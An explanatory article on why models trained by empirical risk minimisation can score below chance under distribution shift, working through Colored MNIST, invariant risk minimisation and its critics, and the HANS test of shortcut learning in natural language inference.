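# Worse than chance: how models trained by empirical risk minimisation fail when the data change

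## Empirical risk minimisation and what "worse than chance" means

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way of training a machine-learning model. An engineer collects past examples with known answers, chooses a family of candidate models, and keeps the one with the lowest average error on those examples. The method has a mathematical guarantee only if the cases the model is used on come from the same source as the examples, in the same proportions. When the two sources differ, which researchers call *distribution shift*, accuracy often drops, occasionally below the score of a coin toss. In one experiment with coloured digits, a classifier's accuracy on a two-way choice fell from 87% to 17% after the link between colour and correct answer changed. In a test of sentence inference, language models got nearly every example of one class wrong. Only the second of these similar-sounding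 results could come from a model that ignored its input.

### Risk, empirical risk and the guarantee

A *loss function* $\ell$ puts a number on a single mistake. For classification the simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *risk* of a classifier $f$ is its average loss over the whole distribution $P$ that generates inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

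With 0–1 loss, the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. An engineer who holds $n$ labelled examples can, however, compute the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the sample, and pick the classifier in the family $\mathcal{F}$ that makes it smallest:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad f_n = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \hat{R}(f)$$

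In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik proposed empirical risk minimisation as a general principle of learning and noted that least squares and maximum likelihood are instances of it.

Why should a low error on the sample mean a low error elsewhere? The answer starts from the law of large numbers, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008). Fix one classifier before looking at any data. Each example is then a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability $R(f)$. If the examples are independent draws from $P$, the share of wrong answers settles on $R(f)$ as the sample grows, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a large miss:

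$$\Pr\left(|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| \geq \epsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 examples, the chance that the sample error is off by two percentage points or more is at most $2e^{-8}$, or about 0.07%.

But ERM chooses its classifier after seeing the data. It searches through many and keeps the one with the lowest empirical risk, which may just be lucky. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme case: a classifier that memorises every training answer and outputs 1 for any input it has not seen. Its empirical risk is zero, but its true error is 50%, because half of all new inputs in their example belong to the other class. To rule this out, the gap between empirical and true risk has to be small for every candidate in the family at once, a condition called uniform convergence. For a finite family, one can multiply Hoeffding's bound by the number of candidates. With a million candidates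 and 10,000 examples, the chance that even one candidate has a gap of four percentage points or more is at most $2 \times 10^{6} \times e^{-32}$, roughly one in 40 million.

Everything so far concerns $R(f)$ under $P$, the distribution behind the training examples. To treat $R(f)$ as the error rate that users will see, we must also assume that the cases in use come from $P$. This assumption is easy to overlook, and distribution shift violates it. The sample error still converges to the risk at the training source, and every additional example from that source tightens the estimate. But users experience the risk at a different source, and the law of large numbers does not guarantee that the sample error converges to that risk. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes the result as a model that training never optimised for the risk in the test domain. *Preventing dataset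 shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a primer for medical researchers, similarly explains that empirical risk is a poor estimate of the expected error if the training patients do not represent the target population.

A test set held out from the training source exposes the memorising classifier, because it measures *in-distribution* accuracy, the accuracy on new data from that source. It cannot measure *out-of-distribution* accuracy, which requires data from elsewhere.

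The requirement of independent draws can also fail during data collection. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists choose carefully which compounds to test. The labelled compounds are therefore not a random sample of all compounds, and a low average error on them may not carry over to the rest.

### Which kinds of shift can reverse a cue

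A joint distribution can be factored as $P(X)P(Y \mid X)$ or $P(Y)P(X \mid Y)$, and shifts are usually classified by which factor changes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tidied up the terminology, which had varied between authors so that the same name could refer to different concepts and the same concept could have several names.

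In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, an app might learn to tell forks from spoons using photographs taken in daylight. Photographs taken in a candlelit restaurant look different, but the correct label for a picture of a fork is still "fork". In *label shift*, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the frequencies of the answers change but $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. More patients have influenza in winter than in summer, for example, but influenza produces the same symptoms in both. In the remaining case, *concept shift*, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. A program that interprets a nod as "yes" would make mistakes in parts of Bulgaria, where a nod traditionally means "no".

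The nod is a complete reversal. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the general form for two classes, in which the probability $p$ of an answer becomes $1-p$ for every input, so that the two tasks directly contradict each other. But a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ can be less extreme. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives the example of doctors lowering the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension. Some patients change class, but high blood pressure still makes the diagnosis more likely.

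Label shift cannot reverse the direction of a cue. The odds of an answer given a cue are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio, and label shift changes only the prior odds, so a cue that raised the odds of influenza before the shift still raises them afterwards. The loss of accuracy can be small. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, a single measurement separates two classes with bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5, and the share of the second class rises from 50% to 80%. If the variance is 0.5, the old boundary at zero still gives 98.3% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for the best boundary under the new proportions.

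Covariate shift would not harm a perfect model. The best possible classifier picks the likelier answer for each input, so it depends only on $P(Y \mid X)$, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. (Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate covariate shift with a case in which the best boundary moves, but they move the bell curve of one class, which changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too.) A real model, however, may rely on only part of the input. In the example of the forks and spoons, suppose that 90% of the training photographs with a white plate show a fork, but that the figure is 10% in another restaurant, which lays its forks on dark plates. The right answer given the whole photograph is the same in both restaurants, but the right answer given only the plate is reversed. Covariate shift therefore does not survive when the features are reduced to the plate. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*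 (2022) formally examines whether it survives a reduction in the set of features. The plate is an *unstable cue*, which other authors call a spurious feature or a shortcut. The shape of the cutlery is a *core feature*, one whose relation to the answer holds in both restaurants.

An experiment on photographs of faces shows how much the distinction matters. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained six network designs to classify gender, with equal numbers of men and women and hair colour as the irrelevant feature. When the networks were trained on people with black or blond hair and tested on people with brown or grey hair, average accuracy fell from 97.85% to 87.81%. In another version, the hair colours kept their overall frequencies, but their relation to gender changed between training and test. Average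 accuracy then fell from 99.13% to 28.34%, and no network scored above 38%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### How accuracy gets below one half

The arithmetic is short. If a two-class classifier always gives the answer that one cue points to, it is right exactly as often as the cue is. A cue that is right 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in use takes accuracy from 90% to 10%. The general formula, which *Footprints of Data in a Classifier* (2024) states for the case where $P(X)$ stays put, weights each possible loss by the change in the probability of the answer. With 0–1 loss it reduces to the average drop in the probability that the classifier's answer is right:

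$$R_{\text{use}}(f) - R_{\text{train}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[P_{\text{train}}(Y = f(X) \mid X) - P_{\text{use}}(Y = f(X) \mid X)\right]$$

For the classifier that sees only the cue, $X$ is the cue and the right-hand side comes to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

A classifier can do worse than chance even if it relies on the cue only some of the time. Suppose it follows the cue in a random fraction $w$ of cases and a core feature in the rest. If the cue is right 10% of the time and the core feature 75% of the time, accuracy is $0.75 - 0.65w$, which is below one half once $w$ passes about 0.38.

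A two-class classifier that scores 17% on data from a new source would score 83% there if someone flipped all its answers. It still uses information in the input, but the wrong way round, whereas a classifier at 50% may have lost that information. An engineer who has only data from the training source has no reason to flip the answers, because doing so would lower accuracy on those data from 87% to 13%. To know that flipping helps, she needs labelled cases from the new source or some other knowledge of the reversal, and with enough labelled cases she could retrain the model instead.

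### Four claims that share one phrase

*Chance level* here means the accuracy expected from uniform random guessing, which is 50% for two classes and 20% for five. Authors also write "below chance" when a model does badly on only one class, when it scores lower than the *majority-class baseline* (the score for always giving the most common answer), or when its *AUC* is under 0.5. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. For a model that gives only yes-or-no answers, AUC equals the average of its accuracies on positives and on negatives. A model can easily be below chance by one of these measures but not by another, as five invented classifiers show.

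| Classifier | Share of positives in test | Accuracy on positives | Accuracy on negatives | Overall accuracy | Majority baseline | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a reversed cue | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Always answers "negative" | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Competent disease screen | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Screen with too low an alarm threshold | 5% | 100% | 40% | 43% | 95% | 0.70 |
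| Screen that flags only healthy people | 5% | 0% | 90% | 85.5% | 95% | 0.45 |

A score far below 50% on a whole balanced test is the strongest evidence of a reversed rule, because neither guessing nor a constant answer can produce it on a large sample. On a small sample, chance alone can push a score well above or below 50%. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached 70% on small two-class datasets with uninformative labels, and on 20 cases a coin toss scores 30% or less about 6% of the time. A low score also does not by itself establish that the world has changed, since someone may have swapped the labels in a file or the evaluation method may be at fault. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* demonstrates such a fault in leave-one-out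 cross-validation, which tests a model on each example after training it on all the others. Suppose a dataset has 50 positives and 50 negatives, and a classifier always predicts the majority class of its training data. When one positive is removed, negatives outnumber positives by 50 to 49, so the classifier wrongly predicts "negative". The reverse happens for every negative, and the measured accuracy is 0% although the true figure is 50%. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that the procedure makes the average training label and the label of the held-out example negatively correlated, which tends to lower the scores of models that lean towards the mean of their training data.

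Near-zero accuracy on one class proves much less. The constant "negative" in the table gets every positive wrong, but it gives the same answer whatever the input, so it has no information about the correct answer to reverse. Testing whether a cue is responsible requires comparing *groups*, sets of examples that share both the correct answer and the value of the cue. If the cutlery app recognises spoons on dark plates but not on white plates, a constant answer cannot explain the failure, and the plate probably does. Overall accuracy may still be high if the affected group is rare.

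A score below the majority baseline often reflects the class balance of the test data more than the quality of the model. *Thought-based interaction*, on brain–computer interfaces, gives the example of 20 trials of one pattern and 60 of another, where always answering with the more common pattern scores 75%. It calls that 75% the chance level, so readers need to check what each paper means by the term. The competent screen in the table scores five points below its baseline but finds nine patients in ten, whereas the baseline finds none, so a high accuracy figure on imbalanced data may be worth nothing.

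An AUC under 0.5, on a sample large enough to exclude luck, means that the model tends to rank positives below negatives. The last screen in the table does this despite an overall accuracy of 85.5%, which would look respectable if the AUC were left out. AUC does not depend on how common the disease is, provided that the mix of patients within each class stays the same, so it suits comparisons between hospitals. It also does not reflect the threshold a hospital chooses. The low-threshold screen has an AUC of 0.70 but wrongly flags 60% of healthy patients.

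## Coloured digits: a classifier that falls from 87% to 17%

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces Colored MNIST, a dataset built to contain a reversed cue. It takes MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and adds colours that predict the answer well in training and badly in the test. The dataset is artificial, but every probability in it is known, unlike in hospital data, so anyone can work out the best rule for the training data on paper and compare a real network with it.

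### How the images get their labels and colours

Each image first gets a preliminary label of 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, or 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9. A random process then flips a quarter of these labels. The resulting labels count as the correct answers, so even a program that read every digit perfectly would score only 75%.

The last step is to colour images labelled 1 red and images labelled 0 green, except for a share that get the opposite colour. This share differs between *environments*, which are sources of data within which the probabilities stay fixed. It is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Red therefore usually means 1 in training and 0 in the test, while the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three environments.

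Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks in three ways and averaged ten runs of each. They used ERM on the pooled training images, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is the remedy the paper proposes, and ERM on greyscale images to remove the colour information. The last two rows of the table give the scores of ideal rules for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
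|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal rule that follows colour | 85% | 10% |
| Ideal rule that follows the digit | 75% | 75% |

### Why colour wins in training

If the two training environments are equally large, the colour is wrong in 15% of the pooled images. The odds that it points to the correct label are 0.85/0.15, or 5.67 to 1. For the digit they are 0.75/0.25, or 3 to 1. Because the label noise and the colour noise are independent, the odds multiply when colour and digit agree and divide when they conflict. In a red 3, for example, the colour favours label 1 and the digit favours label 0, so the odds are 5.67/3, or 1.89 to 1, in favour of label 1. Following the colour is right in 65% of such conflicts. When colour and digit agree, following either gives the same prediction. The best rule for the training data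 is therefore to follow the colour on every image and ignore the digit.

| Which cue points to the correct label? | Share of training images | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Digit only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

ERM is therefore doing its job when it picks colour. A held-out test set from the same two environments would show an accuracy of about 85%, ten points better than the digit can offer. The outcome depends on the label noise. If the experimenters had flipped fewer than 15% of the labels, the digit would have been the better guide and the best training rule would have survived the reversal. (Networks sometimes learn unstable cues even when the core feature is good enough by itself, but the odds calculation does not explain those cases.)

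Unlike in the earlier example of forks and spoons, the right answer given the whole image changes between training and test. A red 3 has label 1 with probability 65% in training and less than 4% in the test, so this is concept shift even for a classifier that uses every pixel.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the problem to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour, and calculate the model that ERM would learn from unlimited data with a squared loss. On a scale from −1 to 1, its output is 0.89 when both bits point to label 1 and 0.31 when only the colour does. The digit changes the strength of the output but never its sign. After the reversal, the model is wrong 90% of the time, though it is confident on many of the images. Its loss is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a model that ignores the image and always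 outputs zero.

### Why the network does not score exactly 85% and 10%

No rule can be right on more than 85% of fresh images from the training environments, yet the ERM networks scored 87.4%. The likely explanation is memorisation, because that score was measured on the training images themselves. Choe, Ham and Park (2020) note in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the original procedure holds out no images from the training environments. With 50,000 training images, chance would rarely move the colour rule's score by more than half a percentage point, so most of the excess must come from the networks fitting some of the random noise in their labels.

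The test score of 17.1% is seven points above the 10% that the colour rule would get. Arjovsky and colleagues say that the ERM model classifies "mainly based on color", so the digit may also have some influence. The formula from the previous section, $0.75 - 0.65w$, gives 17.1% if the network follows the colour in 89% of cases and the digit in the rest. But a network that had learned nothing useful about digits would also score about 17% if it contradicted the colour on a random 9% of images, because the colour is wrong nine times out of ten in the test environment. Some of the extra seven points may therefore come from memorised noise. The published accuracies are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

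According to Kamath and colleagues, a trained network generally departs from the ideal solution because it learns from a finite sample, it may be unable to classify the digits perfectly, and its training algorithm may stop short of the best solution. The greyscale networks fall only about two percentage points short of the possible 75%, so these effects are small here.

### What a general bound guarantees

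Could theory have warned an engineer before the test? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known guarantee for a classifier that meets data from a new source. In the notation of the previous section, and leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it is

$$R_{\text{use}}(f) \leq R_{\text{train}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(P_{\text{train}}, P_{\text{use}}) + R_{\text{joint}}$$

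The first term is the classifier's error at the training source. The second measures how differently the inputs are distributed at the two sources, as far as classifiers in the family $\mathcal{F}$ can tell:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d(P_{\text{train}}, P_{\text{use}}) = \sup_{f, f' \in \mathcal{F}} \left| \Pr_{\text{train}}[f(X) \neq f'(X)] - \Pr_{\text{use}}[f(X) \neq f'(X)] \right|$$

The second term measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers changes from one source to the other, for the pair where this change is largest. The third term, $R_{\text{joint}}$, is the smallest sum of the two errors, $R_{\text{train}} + R_{\text{use}}$, that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

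Let $f^*$ be the classifier with the smallest sum of training error and error in use. The error of $f$ in use is at most the error of $f^*$ in use plus the rate at which the two disagree in use. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in training by at most half the divergence $d$. Their rate of disagreement in training is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these three inequalities proves the bound.

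For the colour rule, the training error is 0.15. To bound the second term from below, compare the colour rule with the digit rule. The table of four cases shows that they disagree on 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, so half the divergence is at least 0.375. The classifier with the best joint error is the digit rule, which is wrong on a quarter of the images in both places, so $R_{\text{joint}}$ is 0.5. The total is

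$$0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025$$

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound provides no guarantee. Without label noise, however, the bound would be tight, because the same calculation would give 0.15 + 0.75 + 0 = 0.90, which is exactly the colour rule's test error.

A more practical problem is that the last two terms are the same for every classifier in the family, so choosing the classifier with the lowest bound means choosing the one with the lowest training error, as ERM does. The bound for the digit rule is 1.125, higher than for the colour rule, although the digit rule is wrong only 25% of the time in the test.

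She could estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart, as Ben-David and colleagues show. For Colored MNIST, that classifier would have to use shape and colour together, because about half of the images are red in every environment. The joint error is harder to estimate because it depends on the correct labels at the new source. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes it as a term that cannot be estimated and that reflects the inherent difficulty of the adaptation problem. Ben-David and colleagues expected it to be small in the cases that matter most, such as spam filters for users who broadly agree on what spam is.

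### How invariant risk minimisation rejects colour

IRM uses the differences between training environments, which ERM ignores by pooling the images. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while the digit's shape does so 75% of the time in both. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping only features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, in the hope that it will also be the same in new ones.

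To make this precise, they split a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The representation must allow a single $w$ to be the best possible classifier in all training environments at once:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \text{ for every training environment } e$$

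Here $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$. Whether the condition rules out colour depends on the loss. With 0–1 loss, "red means 1" is the best rule based on colour in both environments, so the condition would allow colour. With a loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, the best classifier has to output the true probability. For a red image, the probability that the label is 1 is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier on top of colour can be best in both.

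The constraint contains a separate minimisation for each environment, which makes the problem very hard to solve for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty. The network $\Phi$ now produces the prediction itself, and $w$ shrinks to a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the output:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

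The gradient measures whether scaling all the outputs up or down slightly would lower the risk in environment $e$. If it is zero in every environment, no rescaling would lower the risk in any of them. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the gradient counts relative to ordinary accuracy, and $\lambda = 0$ gives back ERM.

A model that uses only colour shows how the penalty works. Trained on the pooled data with cross-entropy, it assigns a probability of 85% to the label that the colour indicates, which is overconfident for the first environment and underconfident for the second. The gradients are +0.087 and −0.087. They cancel in the pooled average, which is why ERM produces this model, but their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. The corresponding digit model has a gradient of zero in both environments but a higher summed risk, 1.12 compared with 0.85. The digit model has the lower total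 of risk and weighted penalty once $\lambda$ is greater than about 19.

On Colored MNIST, IRM reached a test accuracy of 66.9%, about six points below the greyscale networks and nearly 50 above ERM. Its training accuracy was lower than ERM's, at 70.8% compared with 87.4%. However, the penalty can help only if the training environments differ. Choe and colleagues varied the gap between the two colour error rates while holding their average at 20%, and IRM beat random guessing only once the gap reached five percentage points. In another experiment they also varied the label noise between environments, which made the relationship between digit and label unstable too. When the digit varied as much as the colour, test accuracy was close to 50%, and when it varied more, accuracy fell towards ERM's. IRM thus favours whichever feature varies less between the training environments, whether or not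 it is the core feature.

### What the critics found

Kamath and colleagues report that the original experimenters chose the IRM network that scored 66.9% from many with random settings, partly by its accuracy in the test environment, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. An engineer worried about an unknown shift has no data from the test environment to choose with. When Kamath and colleagues reran the experiment with random settings for both methods and a squared loss, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they chose the IRM network by its performance in the training environments, it did notably worse in the test than a model that always outputs zero.

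Their main objection is that the penalty is weaker than the condition it replaces. It checks only whether one common rescaling of all the outputs would lower the loss, so a model can pass while being overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, as long as the two effects cancel in each environment. In their two-bit version of the problem, there is 10% label noise, and the colours are wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Minimising the risk under the penalty's condition then produces a model that relies on colour more than the ERM model does. When the colour reverses, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the truly invariant model. Adding more training environments does not help if the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them. All three models still follow the digit in their yes-or-no answers, so the flaw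 does not reduce accuracy in this example. In real networks, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss.

Making the penalty stricter is risky because finite samples are never perfectly invariant. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling noise by shifting the error rates of three training environments by half a percentage point or less. After the shift, only the model that always outputs zero met the invariance condition exactly.

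Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their mathematical model, each example has some core features and some unstable ones, all following bell curves, and the centres of the unstable ones differ between environments. For linear models, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the unstable features only if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, the unstable features can be combined so that their relation to the label is the same in every training environment. This combination passes the test for invariance and lowers the error, so it does better on the IRM objective than the core features alone. Colored MNIST does not fit the bell-curve model, but it has two environments and only one unstable cue, which makes it an easy case by this count. A set of photographs might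 be harder, with hundreds of unstable features and images from only a handful of places.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that appears invariant but does worse than chance in some new environments. They place a ball around the typical values of the unstable features in each training environment. The classifier uses only the core features inside the balls and all the features outside them, as ERM would. With 1,000 unstable features and balls of moderate size, the formula in their theorem gives the share of training examples outside the balls as no more than about 3 in 100 trillion. The gradient penalty is therefore almost zero, and nobody could distinguish this classifier from the ideal one using a realistic sample. But in a new environment far enough from the old ones, nearly every example lies outside the balls. If the unstable features have also reversed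 strongly enough, the error rate is above 97.5%, minus a small correction.

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that it will often score better on the objective, because it has a lower risk on the rare examples outside the balls. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. It would not work on Colored MNIST, because red 3s and green 3s occur in all three environments. The objection is stronger for hospitals or cameras, where a new site can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Kamath and colleagues also cite a benchmark comparison in which plain ERM did about as well as the best methods for new environments.

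### Tests on text

Choe and colleagues adapted Colored MNIST to film reviews by ending positive sentences with a full stop and negative ones with an exclamation mark, keeping the same error rates. When the punctuation was reversed, a simple ERM model scored 30.4%, while IRM scored 61.4%, level with a model trained on unaltered sentences.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison to test whether it matters how a cue becomes linked to the label. They used three datasets: book reviews that readers found helpful or unhelpful, news articles on four topics, and plots of thrillers and romances. In the first version of each, the label determined the cue, as in Colored MNIST. The cue was a word inserted before common words such as "the" and "of". In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word, which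 statisticians call confounding. In the third, they added nothing to the texts but selected which ones to keep, so that a feature such as the length of a plot description became linked to the label. Each version had two training environments in which the cue's link to the label differed in strength, and a test environment in which that link reversed.

| Origin of the cue | Dataset | Chance level | ERM, in-distribution | ERM, cue reversed | IRM, cue reversed |
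|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Book reviews | 50% | 81.4% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label | News | 25% | 81.0% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label | Film plots | 50% | 81.2% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 50% | 86.9% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding | News | 25% | 86.2% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounding | Film plots | 50% | 74.0% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | Book reviews | 50% | 84.3% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
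| Selection | News | 25% | 92.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection | Film plots | 50% | 79.4% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM did better than ERM after every reversal, but its in-distribution accuracy was 2 to 12 percentage points lower. ERM lost accuracy in all nine cases but fell clearly below chance in only three. Deliberately reversing a cue therefore doesn't always push accuracy below chance. The outcome also depends on how much the model can learn from the rest of the text.

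Grunenwald and colleagues tested this dependence by adding label noise, which makes the words that describe the topic less predictive of the label but leaves the inserted cue as predictive as before. For news articles with a cue that depends on the label, ERM's accuracy after the reversal was 80.7% with no added noise, 41.0% with 20% noise and 30.9% with 25%. This matches the odds calculation for the coloured digits, which predicts that ERM relies more on the cue as the core feature becomes less reliable. For the book reviews, ERM's accuracy was below chance even without added noise, at 41.2%.

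Two details weaken the case for IRM. First, the penalty weight came from a search that compared accuracy after the reversal, so IRM again benefited from data that an engineer would not have. Nearby weights gave similar results for most of the label and selection cues, so the exact choice was not critical there. Second, the search results show ERM ahead of IRM on confounded cues for every dataset, noise level and penalty weight, which contradicts the claim in the accompanying text that all versions of IRM consistently outperform ERM. This unresolved contradiction makes the three confounding rows the least reliable in the table.

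The design also avoids the critics' hardest cases. The experimenters trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and they built the environments so that the cue would vary. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that IRM may behave differently when the whole network can change. They also review earlier work on sentence inference by Dranker and colleagues. In that work, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text and more when researchers built them around a known bias.

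Two further experiments used cues that carry meaning. In the first, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the name Morgan Freeman mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly into negative ones. With a strong penalty, accuracy on reviews with the misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. In the second, a model had to use short biographies to tell two professions apart. The person's gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test. Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The hardest pair was attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar. ERM scored 8.4% on it and IRM scored 47.1%, which is still slightly below chance.

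## Sentence inference: near-zero accuracy where word overlap misleads

The cue in the coloured digits was deliberate, but a similar one got into the training data for *natural language inference*, a standard test of language understanding, by accident. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise *entails* the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. For example, "The artist and the student called the judge" entails "The student called the judge". A popular training set, MNLI, holds 392,702 crowdsourced pairs from several genres of English, each labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral.

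In the example about the judge, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a model could get the answer right by checking for shared words, without working out who called whom. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models do this, and in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* they built a test set called HANS to find out.

### Three shortcuts and the evidence for them in MNLI

HANS targets three rules of thumb that often give the right answer but are not logically valid. For each rule, the table gives a sentence pair on which it fails and the numbers of MNLI training pairs that support and contradict it.

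| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | MNLI pairs in support | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (*lexical overlap*) | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken run of words from the premise (*subsequence*) | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
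| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (*constituent*) | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The rules are nested, because every grammatical unit in the premise is a run of words, and every run of words in the premise is made up of its words. The counts for lexical overlap therefore include the counts for all the other rules.

In MNLI pairs where the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, "entailment" is the right answer 89% of the time, so overlap is about as reliable as colour was in the pooled training images of Colored MNIST. Unlike the digit in Colored MNIST, which label noise made less reliable than the colour, the core feature in MNLI, the grammar of the two sentences, gives the right answer even for the 261 exceptions. A perfect minimiser of training error would therefore not follow the shortcut, but a model that got all 261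 exceptions wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy.

A model may not learn much about grammar even from those exceptions. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model could fit these pairs with another shortcut, predicting "contradiction" whenever that pattern appears.

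### What HANS found

McCoy and colleagues wrote 30 sentence templates, ten for each rule. The rule gives the right answer in five of the ten and the wrong answer in the other five. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, using nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis merely for being absurd. Where a pair depended on a particular use of a verb, such as "believed" followed by a clause, they chose only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant use. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

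McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN uses a grammatical parse of each sentence. BERT is a larger network that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and they *fine-tuned* it, meaning they continued its training on MNLI. The overall scores in the table are averages of the six HANS categories, which are equal in size.

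| Model | MNLI test | Entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent | Not entailed: overlap / subsequence / constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% | 55% |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time. Their accuracy was therefore nearly perfect where that answer was right, and under 10% in nine of the twelve results where it was wrong.

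BERT scored 39% on non-entailed conjunctions, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in the example about the doctors and the lawyer. McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the information to tell a subject from an object, because earlier work had found that it handled subject–verb agreement well. They think MNLI did not make clear how that information bears on inference.

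The test is harder than MNLI for people too, though their mistakes look different. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, and three annotators with a background in linguistics averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on both labels, with 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the rest. (These figures leave out 105 of the 200 workers, who had failed at least one simple control question.)

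### Are these models below chance?

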